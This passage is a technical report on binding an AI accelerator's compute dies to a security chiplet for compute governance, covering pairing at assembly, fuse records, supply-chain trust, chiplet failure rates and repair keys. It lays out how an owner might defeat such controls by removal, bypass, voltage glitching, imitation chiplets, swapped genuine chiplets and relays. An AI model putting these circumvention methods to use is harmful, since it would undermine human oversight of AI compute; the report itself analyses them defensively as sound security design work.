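# Binding an AI accelerator's compute dies to its security chiplet

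## The dies, the package and the attacks

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of machine learning, chiefly the multiplication of large matrices. Companies train and run the largest AI models on many thousands of accelerators at once. The bigger accelerators tend to contain several dies, single pieces of silicon that the maker produces separately and then mounts in one package. A die made to work with others in this way is called a chiplet. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in such packages, lists AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA among the companies that have adopted the approach.

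Some researchers and legislators would like accelerators to restrict or report their own use. An accelerator might, for example, run only with a valid licence, or report its location or how much computation it has done. Such a function needs secret keys and some logic, which a designer can put on a separate die, the security chiplet. Whoever holds the accelerator could then try to remove, bypass or replace that die. Binding covers all the measures that make a compute die, the die that does the arithmetic, useless without its own security chiplet.

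### Inside the package

In this example, the package is a flat square a few centimetres across. Its bottom layer is the package substrate, a small circuit board whose underside connects to the server. The interposer on top of it is a layer of silicon or organic material that carries very fine wires. A passive interposer contains only wiring, while an active one also has circuits. Two compute dies lie edge to edge in the middle of the interposer. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) along their outer sides hold the AI model's weights and intermediate results. The security chiplet, far smaller than its neighbours, sits in a corner. Tiny solder bumps join every die to the wires below.

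Other packages replace the full interposer with bridges, small pieces of silicon that connect only the neighbouring edges of two dies. Makers can also stack dies and join them by hybrid bonding, which bonds their copper and insulator surfaces directly, without solder. These choices largely determine how hard it is to remove a die.

Suppose a program on the server needs to multiply two matrices. The server's main processor sends a command over PCIe, the standard link between a computer and its add-in devices. The command enters the package from below and reaches a control circuit on the first compute die, which divides the work between the two compute dies. Each die fetches its share of the numbers from HBM across the interposer, multiplies them and writes the result back. Much more data moves between the dies and HBM than over PCIe. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part study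 commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, put the memory traffic of NVIDIA's H100 accelerator at about 3 terabytes per second, against 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe.

When the package boots, before the command arrives, the security chiplet checks a licence and sends a permission across the interposer. A circuit in the compute die, called the enforcement point, keeps the arithmetic units idle until it receives that permission. In this layout the command does not need to pass through the security chiplet, and only a short message has to cross the wires between the two dies.

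Petrie and Aarne favour a more intrusive position for their own proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). A small "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator and check its work against agreed rules. In their preferred design, this processor has direct access to an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. An interlock can monitor everything that passes through it without anyone having to trust the accelerator's inner workings, but it has to keep up with the traffic. They list a chiplet next to the accelerator die as one of several ways to build it.

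### A separate die, or a corner of the compute die

The economic case for a separate die comes from *Security Helper Chiplets* (Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh, 2025), by researchers from the University of California, Los Angeles and Intel. The paper models the cost of general security functions, such as encryption engines and malware detectors, rather than governance, so its figures are only a rough guide here.

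Part of the saving comes from making the security die on an older fabrication process. Cryptographic logic works well on one, so it doesn't need the recent, expensive process that compute dies require. In the model, ordinary dies use a 7-nanometre process and the security die uses a 65-nanometre process, which costs less per wafer and produces fewer defects.

The rest comes from reuse. The model makes the design cost of a product family proportional to ku + r(1 − u), where k is the number of variants, u is the share of the design work that variants cannot reuse, and r is a factor that falls as reuse gets easier. With the chosen values, u = 0.1 and r = 1, six variants need 1.5 times the design work of one. A maker who instead builds the security function into each of six single-die products does the whole design six times.

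Extra dies also add costs, though. Each one has to be placed and bonded, and a single bad connection can ruin the package. The model therefore divides a chiplet's cost by the bonding yield per connection, raised to the power of the number of connections. If 99.999 per cent of connections succeed (an illustrative figure), a chiplet with 1,000 of them fails in about one package in a hundred, and one with 10,000 in almost one in ten. With all costs included, the chiplet version became cheaper beyond six variants. An accelerator maker might pass that threshold by using the same security chiplet over several generations, but the model does not cover that case.

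Petrie and Aarne add that a dedicated processor could be easier to trust. It can be much smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and its designer could publish the full design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Auditors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly selected chips. This would help most where two governments rely on the same hardware and neither trusts the manufacturer.

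The same authors also give the best reasons for the opposite choice, which is to put the security function on the compute die. A signal that stays inside one die is much harder to alter than one that runs through the package. The factory also prints both parts from the same mask, the stencil for the circuit, so nobody can divert a batch of compute dies before the security part is added.

Williams and colleagues raise a different objection to the security chiplet, which is that it can check only the traffic that reaches it, so a malicious neighbouring die may bypass it. They would put the security logic into an active interposer, which all traffic between dies has to cross, and they report a slowdown of about 4 per cent on a 64-core research design. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares a single guarantee processor with thousands of small security blocks spread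 over the compute die, and judges the single processor easier to shield but also a single point of failure. The security logic could also go in the HBM stacks. Petrie and Aarne point out that these are difficult to make and that every leading accelerator needs them, so an owner could hardly discard them to get rid of the security logic. However, current HBM has little or no programmable logic.

Putting the security function on the compute die seems to protect it better against a determined owner, while a separate die is cheaper and easier to audit. The function could also be split. Aghanoury and colleagues added delays of two or eight clock cycles to frequent and rare events in a simulated processor, and concluded that checks on frequent events should stay on the main chip while checks on rare events could move to a security chiplet. A licence check is very rare, whereas permission to run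 each calculation is needed frequently. This suggests that the keys and the licence logic can go on the security chiplet, but the enforcement point belongs on the compute die. Somebody can then attack the link between the two.

### What exists in late 2026

No accelerator on the market appears to carry a governance function on a separate die. The evidence is indirect but fairly consistent. In April 2026 Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms for AI governance and labelled guarantee-processor designs "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. In July Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, cited similar work to support the view that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals. Their own circuit, which slows an accelerator by rationing its on-chip memory, exists in simulation and sits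 on the compute die.

Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. The H100 has a root of trust, the circuit whose keys and first code every later security check relies on, and Ansari notes that NVIDIA fuses the keys into the accelerator at manufacture. But its purpose is to protect customers' data in shared data centres. NVIDIA has rejected the idea of using such circuits against the owner. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company's position that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

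Location reporting has advanced faster than restriction, mainly through software. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it was expanding its export-control compliance programmes. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company will require "neoclouds" (newer firms that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use a tool named Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

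The Chip Security Act, a pending American bill against smuggling, would change little, because a maker could comply without designing a new die. In mid-November the bill was still a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as ways to satisfy it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, whose definition covers a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism".

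Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that, once a manufacturer starts work on built-in hardware, the new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development. If work started at the end of 2026, that would happen between 2030 and 2034.

### Keys, signatures and fuses

Binding uses a few standard cryptographic tools. The basic one is a pair of matching numbers, a private key that its holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. The holder can use the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one bit of the message has changed.

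*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the licence provider signs each licence and the accelerator checks the signature with the provider's public key, stored in memory that nobody can modify. Counterfeit licences fail this check. Each licence also names the device it is for, so it cannot be used on a second accelerator, and carries a number that increases with each new licence, so the accelerator can reject an old one.

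A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device. The factory signs one for each security chiplet. A compute die that stores only the factory's public key can check the certificate of any security chiplet the factory made.

Certificates are public, so showing one proves little. The compute die therefore sends the security chiplet a challenge containing a nonce, a number used once, and the chiplet signs the nonce and returns the signature. This is called challenge and response. Recordings of earlier replies don't help an attacker, because the next nonce will almost certainly be different. With random 128-bit nonces, even a billion recordings give only about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance that the next challenge matches one of them. In mutual authentication, both dies prove their identities this way. During the exchange, they can also agree on a session key, a temporary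 key that protects later messages.

Fuses, which are memory cells that the maker can write only once, store the keys and identities permanently. Some designs use antifuses, which start disconnected and become permanently connected when the maker applies a high voltage.

All of these tools are limited because a signature proves that somebody has the private key but proves nothing about the silicon that holds it. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of an owner who reads the key out of one accelerator and loads it into another in a different country. The second accelerator could then answer location checks in place of the first.

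### Five attacks by the owner

Most research on chiplet security addresses supply-chain threats. Williams and colleagues consider an attacker who hides a malicious circuit in one chiplet, with the owner of the finished system as the victim. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) addresses cloned, overproduced and substituted chiplets in packages assembled from several vendors' parts. Governance functions need a different threat model, since the user may want to defeat them. Ma and colleagues allow for an attacker with physical access but assume that nobody can alter the on-chip hardware, which excludes most of the problem that binding has to solve.

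From here on, the attacker is the owner of the hardware, with physical access, time and many units. O'Gara and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish attackers who spend little and fear discovery, attackers who spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and attackers who spend a lot and do not mind being discovered. The last group is the hardest to defend against. An attacker who owns many units can ruin some while learning and harvest parts from others. Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing sensitive data may take only one compromised device, while getting round licensing restrictions may take thousands or millions. An attack that costs a lot per unit may therefore be tolerable when the attacker needs many units. The greater danger is a class break, an attack that, once found, works on every unit of a design at little further cost.

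The simplest attack is removal, in which the owner runs the compute dies without the security chiplet, either by taking it off or by obtaining the dies before it is fitted.

In a bypass, the chiplet stays in place and may work perfectly, but the attacker interferes with what happens around it. The attacker might forge the permission on the wires, disturb the enforcement point until it lets work through, or let the chiplet complete its checks at boot and then take over the connection. Petrie and Aarne describe a related attack on existing devices, in which a well-timed disturbance of the supply voltage makes a signature check pass when it should fail.

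A third attack replaces the security chiplet with a die or external circuit that imitates it. A crude imitation plays back recorded messages, while a good one contains a private key taken from a genuine chiplet, so checking its signatures cannot distinguish it from the original.

The replacement can also be a genuine security chiplet. The attacker takes it from another unit, perhaps one with a more permissive licence or one from a scrapped server, and fits it next to a restricted compute die. The chiplet's key and certificate are real, but it belongs to a different accelerator.

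In a relay attack, the attacker keeps the genuine chiplet elsewhere and passes the compute die's challenges and the chiplet's replies between them over a connection. One licensed chiplet could in principle serve many compute dies this way. A relay could also defeat a location report, because the security chiplet could be in an approved data centre while the compute dies run in another country.

### What binding has to achieve

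Removing the security chiplet fails as an attack if, by default, the compute die refuses to run without permission. If the die instead runs until it receives an order to stop, an attacker can defeat the control by cutting a wire. But with refusal as the default, any fault in the security chiplet or its wiring also stops an honest owner's accelerator. Petrie and Aarne include reliability and rare false alarms among their design goals for that kind of reason.

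A certificate check rejects a fake that has no genuine key, but it accepts a genuine chiplet from another unit. Binding therefore also needs individual identity, which means the compute die must hold a record of one particular chiplet and reject all others. Pairing writes this record. Individual identity also limits the damage from a stolen key, because a copy of one chiplet's key works only with the compute dies paired with that chiplet. Without individual identity, a single extracted key could be a class break that defeats the check in every unit.

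To prevent replay attacks, each permission has to be a reply to a new nonce, so that an old reply can't be reused. The same rule has to apply to licences, or an owner could restore an old one after the provider has withdrawn it.

An accelerator may run for weeks between boots, so if it is checked only at boot, an attacker who takes over the wires after the exchange has until the next boot to act. Binding must therefore continue after boot, either by protecting later messages with the session key or by making permissions expire quickly. The overhead is negligible for short permission messages but grows if the designer also protects the working data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all PCIe traffic of an H100 would take about 0.5 per cent of its computing power, and encrypting all HBM traffic about 11 per cent.

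Two attacks remain possible in some form even when all four requirements are met. In the first, an attacker bypasses the enforcement point inside the compute die, where messages from the security chiplet no longer matter and the only protection is the difficulty of altering the silicon. In the second, an attacker relays messages between the compute die and the security chiplet it was paired with. That chiplet has the right identity and can answer every new nonce correctly for as long as the connection holds. The added delay can reveal a relay, because a signal crosses the package and returns in well under a nanosecond, whereas a detour to a building 100 kilometres away adds at least a millisecond in optical fibre. But if the chiplet takes several milliseconds to compute a signature, and the compute die has to allow for some variation in that time, a delay of that size can go unnoticed.

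## Pairing the dies at assembly and after a repair

Pairing records each die's specific partner. This manufacturing step is short, but its timing affects how many good dies the maker wastes and what a thief can do with dies stolen before pairing.

### From wafer to locked package

The chip factory makes many dies at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Before the wafer is cut, a test machine touches each die with fine probes to find the bad ones, because one bad die could spoil a whole package. The assembler, often a different company, then cuts the wafer and bonds the good dies to the interposer. A second test checks the complete package. Pairing comes next, and then the maker permanently locks the fuses and the test connections.

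Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their products, uses a similar order. In the sequence in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the tester unlocks a blank chip, tests it on the wafer and writes the passwords that control later steps. It then writes most of the remaining fuses, including a secret seed for the chip's identity key, and collects a certificate request. A protected signing machine checks and signs the request. The tester moves the chip into its production state only after this signing. Fuses also hold this state, so a chip can't return to an earlier one. These steps give a single chip its identity, and in a package of several dies, the maker could add pairing just before the move to production.

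The maker could instead pair the dies during the wafer test, when the probes are already in contact, but the fuses that record the pairing cannot be rewritten afterwards. Suppose a package needs eight compute dies and one security chiplet, and each has a 1 per cent chance (an illustrative figure) of being lost or damaged between the wafer test and bonding. If the dies are unpaired, the assembler replaces a missing one with another from the tray, and only 1 per cent of dies are lost. If the maker has already paired them in sets of nine, about 8.6 per cent of the sets will lack at least one member, and the surviving dies will have fuses that record a partner that is no longer available.

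Pairing after bonding but before the package test wastes less. If nobody can take the package apart, the maker loses all nine dies when the test fails, whether or not they are paired. But if rework is possible, the maker can reuse the good dies, provided their fuses are still blank. The test may also find one bad compute die in a package that the maker can still sell with seven, and pairing after the test records only those seven.

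Locking also has to cover the unused fuses. An owner can't erase the record of the original chiplet, but if a compute die has an empty slot for another partner, the owner could try to write an imitation's identity there. Each partition of Caliptra's fuse memory has a checksum field, and once the tester writes the checksum, the hardware blocks further changes to that partition.

The test connections matter just as much, because they reach circuits deep inside the die. Caliptra lets the maker reopen them on a production chip with a signed request. OpenTitan, another open root of trust, does not. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* explains that an outsider could take over the chip during debugging without its processor detecting it. OpenTitan's rule seems safer for a compute die, since a stolen debugging key might open every unit of a design. The rule also has some practical backing, because OpenTitan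 is now in production, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026).

### Dies diverted before pairing

A compute die that runs freely until it is paired is attractive to steal, because a thief can use it without having to get past a security chiplet. An empty partner record must therefore mean that the die accepts no partner.

AMD's Platform Secure Boot, a feature of processors already on sale, has the opposite default. AMD ships the processors unlocked, and they work at first on any computer maker's board, according to ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware. The first use on a board with the feature enabled sets fuses that tie the processor to that computer maker's signing key. This arrangement is convenient for AMD's customers and protects them against malicious boot code, but a processor stolen on its way to the computer maker works normally.

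OpenTitan has the safer default. Its chips start in a state called RAW, where they can do nothing except move to the first test state, and only with the right password. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, says Google's older Titan security chip also has a raw state with no features enabled, which deters wafer theft. OpenTitan has locked states for transport, so the maker can lock each die again after the wafer test, before shipping it to the assembler.

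Testing is the weak point because a tester has to exercise the arithmetic units, so a compute die in its test state may calculate without any permission. Anyone with the test password could keep it in that state. Every OpenTitan device has the same password for leaving the RAW state built into its circuit design, so a leak would unlock every stolen wafer. The maker can choose a different password for each die in the later, locked states, so that a leaked password unlocks only that die. A designer could also restrict the test state to built-in test patterns, which would make a diverted die nearly useless for AI work even with the password.

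A thief with working bare dies still has to package them with an interposer and scarce HBM stacks. That rules out most thieves, but probably not a state with its own packaging industry.

Chip designers have tried for years to make chips that stay useless until the rightful owner activates them, usually to stop a factory from making extra copies to sell. *Threats on Logic Locking* (Azar, Kamali and colleagues, 2019) reviews a decade of such schemes, which hide a chip's function behind a secret key, and the attacks that broke many of them. Those attacks do not carry over directly to a password check at the start of a die's life, because it is a simpler mechanism than hidden logic. Their success is still a good reason to test an inert-by-default die against attackers who already own working samples.

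### Four ways to record a pair

**A shared secret.** The maker can write the same secret number into both dies. Each die then proves that it knows the number, using a smaller circuit than signatures require. Intel engineers patented a way for authenticated code to transfer this kind of secret, an encryption key, from one root of trust to another on the same computer (Smith, Smith and Wiseman, 2014, *Introduction of discrete roots of trust*).

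The drawback is that several dies hold the secret. If the whole package shares one secret, an attacker can read whichever of the nine dies is easiest. A separate secret for each compute die limits the damage to that die, unless the attacker reads the chiplet, which holds them all. The factory's test machine also handles the secrets if it writes them, and a leaked list of secrets kept for repairs would compromise every accelerator on it. The dies can avoid this exposure at the factory by generating the secret between themselves. Synopsys' *Chiplet Security* advertises circuits that derive keys from the random start-up values of ordinary on-chip memory, and says the keys are known only within the package.

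Each die can generate its own private key and store **a hash of its partner's public key**. A hash is a short number computed from a longer message so that nobody can feasibly find another message with the same hash. At boot, the partner presents its full public key, and the die checks it against the stored hash before asking for a signature.

Nothing in this record is secret. An attacker who reads a compute die's fuses learns which chiplet it accepts but can't imitate that chiplet without extracting its private key, which unlocks only the compute dies in the same package. Once the maker has locked the fuses, no key stolen from the factory can change the existing pairs.

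The maker can sign a **pair certificate** stating that a particular compute die and a particular chiplet belong together. To check it, the compute die needs its own identity and the maker's public key, which can be built into the circuit. The certificate can be stored in ordinary memory because altering it invalidates the signature. The patent application *Securing Communications with Security Processors Using Platform Keys* (2023) describes a similar certificate for computers, which combines a computer's public key with binding information.

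Certificates are too large to store in fuses, at least if their signatures must withstand a quantum computer. The Caliptra guide gives 96 bytes for a conventional signature and 4,627 bytes for a quantum-resistant one. A certificate's main advantage is that the maker can issue a new one after a repair. This also makes theft of the signing key very dangerous, because the thief can certify any two dies as a pair, including a compute die and an imitation security chiplet, in every unit the maker has sold. The thief still has to fit the imitation to each accelerator, but no longer has to break the accelerator's cryptography.

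In a **check for a genuine model**, the compute die accepts any chiplet with a certificate from the factory. This makes repair easy and requires no record of individual chiplets. But it allows a class break, because an attacker who extracts the private key from one chiplet can use it to pass the check on every accelerator that accepts the same certificates.

Even without a stolen key, this check can't stop an owner from swapping genuine chiplets between two accelerators. Each chiplet gives a valid response, and nothing in the compute dies' fuses identifies which chiplet they were paired with.

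| Record | Theft from one unit | Theft from the maker | Stops a swap of genuine chiplets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared secret | Opens that package, or one compute die if each has its own secret | A stored list of secrets opens every unit on it | Yes |
| Hash of partner's public key | Chiplet's private key opens its own package | Opens no locked unit | Yes |
| Pair certificate | Chiplet's private key opens its own package | Signing key opens every unit | Yes |
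| Genuine-model check | Any chiplet's private key opens every unit | Signing key opens every unit | No |

Hashes look like the best record for a maker who expects few repairs. Pair certificates come second and become more attractive as repairs become more common.

Intel's patent application *Platform Security Mechanism* (2022) is an early description of the problem of swapped parts, but its concern is keeping a computer working after its owner replaces the processor. The chipset, the companion chip for input and output, stays soldered to the board. If the old processor encrypted a file with its own key, the new one can't read it, and the computer may fail to start. In the proposed remedy, the processor and chipset authenticate each other and store an identity key, which they use to recognise each other at the next start. If they can't, they exchange certificates, check that their security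 versions are compatible and set up a new identity key.

This suits an honest owner who has bought a new processor. In an accelerator it would defeat the binding, because a genuine chiplet from another unit would also pass, and the compute dies would then record that chiplet as their partner. The exchange that uses the record at each boot must therefore stop if the partner doesn't match it.

### The fuse budget

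In a package with eight compute dies and one security chiplet, each compute die records only the chiplet, which takes 256 fuse bits with a 256-bit hash. The chiplet must record all eight compute dies, which takes 8 × 256 = 2,048 bits. The whole package therefore needs 4,096 bits.

Fuses occasionally give a wrong reading, so the maker adds spare bits for error correction. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 and can correct one wrong bit in each resulting group of 72. This raises the totals to 288 bits for a compute die and 2,304 for the chiplet. A cruder method is to store every bit three times and take the majority value, which needs 768 bits for a compute die and 6,144 for the chiplet.

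These amounts are modest. The Caliptra fuse map includes sixteen general-purpose, non-secret slots of 256 bits each, and the eight partner hashes would fill half of them. Caliptra's own key hashes are 384 bits long. With hashes of that length, a compute die would need 384 bits and the chiplet 3,072.

The chiplet could also store one hash of the complete list of eight public keys and keep the list itself in ordinary memory. That cuts its record from 2,048 bits to 256, but replacing a single compute die then invalidates the whole record. The dies' identity secrets together take more storage than the partner record. Each die needs a secret from which to derive its identity, and Caliptra uses a 512-bit seed for that. Synopsys's memory-based keys would remove the need to store this secret in fuses.

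### Writing the record in an untrusted plant

The assembler handles every die while the fuses can still be programmed. A dishonest assembler could copy secrets as the test machine writes them, or enrol an imitation chiplet's key in place of the real one's. It could also pair a chiplet with extra compute dies and sell those dies separately.

Google dealt with part of this problem for Titan, the security chip in its data-centre machines. An outside company tests and packages the chips, which receive their identities in a secure room at its plant. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes a fully automated process with no people in the room. Each new chip checks the signature on the setup program, generates a secret with its own random number generator and burns it into its own fuses. The machine that runs the process contains another Titan chip, the Scribe. Without ever receiving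 the secret, the Scribe signs the new chip's public key and sends it to a Google registry.

Google also planned for theft of the Scribe. The Scribe keeps its signing key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so each time it starts it must fetch an encrypted copy that no other Scribe can decrypt. Setting up that copy requires a quorum, a minimum number of key holders acting together.

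A maker could extend this method to pairing. Each die would generate its own keys and exchange public keys with the other across the interposer. Before writing a hash, each would check that the maker had certified the other's key, which would keep out an uncertified imitation. Both dies would then sign a statement of what they had recorded. The registry would reject a second pairing for any die already listed, and the chiplet's firmware would allow at most eight partners.

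The maker can also keep control of the pairing command. *Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation* (Edwards, 2021) reports that Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida proposed a security module inside the plant that communicates with every chiplet and with a remote service. The chip's owner could then control testing remotely and prevent overproduction. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, which promotes a supplier's security products, recommends authenticating chiplets at assembly as well as at boot, because somebody could swap one anywhere in the supply chain.

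Some researchers want to avoid relying on any one party. In *SAFE-SiP*, Tashdid and Farheen (2025) object that existing schemes assume a trustworthy assembler and expose the chiplets' signatures to other vendors. They propose multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. In *AuthenTree*, Tashdid and colleagues distribute the check over several chiplets to avoid making a central security chip a single point of failure. These proposals fit packages with parts from many rival vendors, but they are less useful when one maker designs all the dies and the later owner is the adversary.

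They also don't remove trust altogether. *InterPUF* (2026), which identifies chiplets by small physical differences, assumes that no single company in the chain is fully trustworthy, but enrolment, the step that collects the reference data for later checks, still takes place in a trusted environment. Pairing has the same difficulty, because somebody has to be sure, at least once, that the right two dies are communicating with each other.

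Auditors can check the outcome afterwards, for example by taking a random sample of finished packages, requesting a signed copy of each die's record and comparing it with the registry. If 1 per cent of packages had false records, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one package in 10,000 had false records, auditors would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance.

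Sampling can't find a compute die that never reached a registered package, so auditors also have to count the dies. The number that passed the wafer test should equal the number in finished packages, in stock and destroyed combined. OpenTitan has a feature that is useful for checking the destroyed dies. A chip in its scrap state is disabled except for one connection, through which an inspector can still read the state.

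If several governments rely on the accelerators, they may not trust the maker's registry either. For a similar list of device keys, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacture publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them. A key in one table but not in another would show that something had gone wrong, though not who was responsible.

### When the security chiplet fails

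Binding means that the whole accelerator stops working if one small part, the security chiplet, fails. Suppose 0.1 per cent of security chiplets fail permanently each year, which is only an assumption because no accelerator of this kind is in service. A fleet of 100,000 would then lose 100 accelerators a year, or about 500 in five years. With eight compute dies in each package, 800 working compute dies would become useless every year, along with the memory beside them.

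An operator that used the whole fleet for one training run would have to deal with such a failure about every three and a half days, which is rare by present standards. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, mostly at Meta, expect a failure every 18 minutes in a run of 100,000 accelerators (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). That is about 29,000 failures a year, to which the chiplets would add a third of one per cent.

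Most of those failures do not involve a dead accelerator, however. In a run on about 32,000 accelerators, Salpekar and colleagues traced 22.9 per cent of the interruptions to HBM, 18 per cent to PCIe devices and 7.4 per cent to faulty computation in the accelerator. Other interruptions came from software bugs, network cables or routine maintenance. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that allow training to resume on the same hardware from those that need a reset, repair or replacement. It cites a study of 256 accelerators in which restarting the training processes fixed 73 per cent of failures.

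Good data on permanent losses are scarcer. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* derives an annual failure rate of about 9 per cent from an earlier Meta run, in which accelerators and their memory caused 220 interruptions among 16,384 units in 54 days. That figure counts every interruption as a dead accelerator, so the true rate of loss on that cluster was probably much lower. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM for monthly hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. It is unclear how many of these failures involved the accelerators.

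Warranty claims give another indication of failure rates. Warranty Week (2026) reports that NVIDIA's claims rose from 0.17 per cent of product sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 0.90 per cent in the fourth, and that AMD's came to 0.69 per cent for the year. These percentages are based on the value of claims rather than the number of failed units, and they cover more than data-centre accelerators. If the permanent failure rate of accelerators is around 1 per cent a year, a chiplet with an annual rate of 0.1 per cent would increase it by a tenth.

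A package with many dies can also fail in new ways. Meta's *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists memory-access faults across several chiplets among the problems its engineers had to solve with AMD's MI350X accelerator. The accelerator's rate of training failures has since fallen to less than half its peak. That suggests a new security chiplet might be least reliable in its first year, when operators have the least experience with it.

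Temporary faults may well cause more trouble than permanent ones. The closest existing comparison is NVIDIA's GPU System Processor, a small control processor that takes over some work from the server's main processor. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two and a half years of error records from a research system with 1,168 NVIDIA accelerators. It found this processor to be the most vulnerable hardware component. More than 99 per cent of the processor's errors put the whole accelerator into an error state, and recovery required restarting the server. In one incident, the server was out of use for 23 hours.

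The control processor does far more than a security chiplet would, so its error rate may be a poor guide to the chiplet's. But everything else would depend on the security chiplet too, so if it stopped responding, a large amount of working silicon would stop with it. Cui and colleagues blame the control processor's problems on a lack of robust error detection and recovery, which a designer could build into a security chiplet from the start.

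Another remedy is to put two security chiplets in each package and let either give permission, so that the accelerator would stop working only if both failed. If the chiplets failed independently at a rate of 0.1 per cent a year, this would happen to one accelerator in a million each year, or to one in the fleet of 100,000 every ten years. Each compute die would need 512 bits for its partner records instead of 256, and an attacker would need to break only one of the two chiplets.

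Petrie and Aarne mention using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, with a majority vote. If that vote decided permissions, an attacker would have to break two of the three processors, and a fault in one would not stop the accelerator. The fleet would lose about three accelerators in ten years, again assuming independent failures, and each compute die would need 768 bits. This might be worth the additional silicon where governments don't trust a single supplier, but it seems excessive just to prevent a loss of 0.1 per cent.

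### Scrapping the package or pairing it again

The simplest response to a dead chiplet is to scrap the package. In the example, the operator would lose 0.1 per cent of its accelerators each year this way. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would typically accept a 1 to 2 per cent increase in total cost for security hardware. Five years of scrapping at this rate would account for about half a percentage point of that increase.

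Scrapping needs no repair key, so nobody can steal one. OpenTitan's PROD_END production state suits this policy because a chip in that state can never enter the repair state, even with a password. The maker would still have to make sure that scrapped packages are destroyed, since their parts are useful to an attacker. Caliptra erases a chip's secret fuses when the chip enters its scrap state, but a chiplet that no longer responds can't carry out the erasure.

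The alternative is an authorised service that fits a new chiplet and pairs it with the old compute dies, though this may be impossible in some packages. The service also has to update the pairing record. If the record is a pair certificate, the service signs a new one. If it is a hash in fuses, the maker has to have left a spare slot that opens only on a signed command, and the compute die has to mark the old slot as invalid. Caliptra does much the same for the keys that approve its firmware, with sixteen slots for their hashes and further fuses to cancel a key in the field. One spare slot per compute die would take another 256 bits and allow one repair.

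The compute dies would then accept any new security chiplet authorised with a particular key. Anyone who stole that key could pair an imitation chiplet with any accelerator that has a spare slot. Petrie and Aarne list the theft of authorisation keys among the attacks on their own proposal. The maker could require a quorum for each signature, as Google does for its Titan keys, or give every accelerator a different repair password. OpenTitan takes the second approach, so a leaked password affects only one chip. But the maker has to store all the passwords, and a thief who copied them all could do as much as one who stole a single master key.

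A rough calculation shows how secure the repair key must be. Let f be the share of accelerators that lose their chiplet in a year, and p the chance that somebody steals the key in the same year. In a fleet of N accelerators, scrapping the affected units loses fN of them a year. The repair service saves these units, but a stolen key could mean losing control of up to N units, an expected loss of pN. If an uncontrolled accelerator is as bad as a scrapped one, the service is worthwhile only when p is smaller than f, which is 0.1 per cent a year here.

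This threshold could shift in either direction. A thief would still need to fit an imitation to each accelerator, and if that is expensive, far fewer than N units are at risk. But a government that wanted the restrictions might consider one uncontrolled accelerator much worse than one scrapped. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the repair. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, scrapping seems the better choice on risk alone, and the case for repair becomes serious only if chiplets fail ten times as often.

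A repair key can also be lost, which would stop all repairs, or its holder can refuse to use it. A maker might turn away customers who buy used accelerators or go to independent workshops, a dispute phone owners already face. A government could order the maker to refuse repairs in a rival country. In the example, the fleet there would then shrink by 100 accelerators a year, which is slow for a sanction but could still deter buyers.

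ServeTheHome suggests letting owners of AMD's locked processors permanently release them from their computer maker. A released processor could never use the security feature again, but it would work in any computer with the feature switched off. This makes sense when the lock exists to protect the owner, but the same release would leave a compute die with no binding to its security chiplet.

If a maker offers re-pairing, it can keep the key in one guarded plant. Operators would send in the failed accelerator and receive a replacement, as they might for any other fault. Auditors could compare the number of new pairings with the number of dead chiplets returned. The plant would also have to copy the old chiplet's licence history from the registry into the new chiplet. Without that history, the new chiplet could accept a licence that the provider had withdrawn.

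## Mutual authentication each time the package boots

A pairing record has no effect until a die compares it with the partner actually present. The die must do this every time the package powers on, because an owner can change what the die is connected to while the power is off.

### One complete boot

The worked example below combines standard cryptographic steps, but no accelerator on the market appears to run this exchange between two dies. Each compute die has a hash of the security chiplet's public key in its fuses, and the chiplet has the hashes of all eight compute dies' keys. All eight dies go through the same steps, so the example covers only one.

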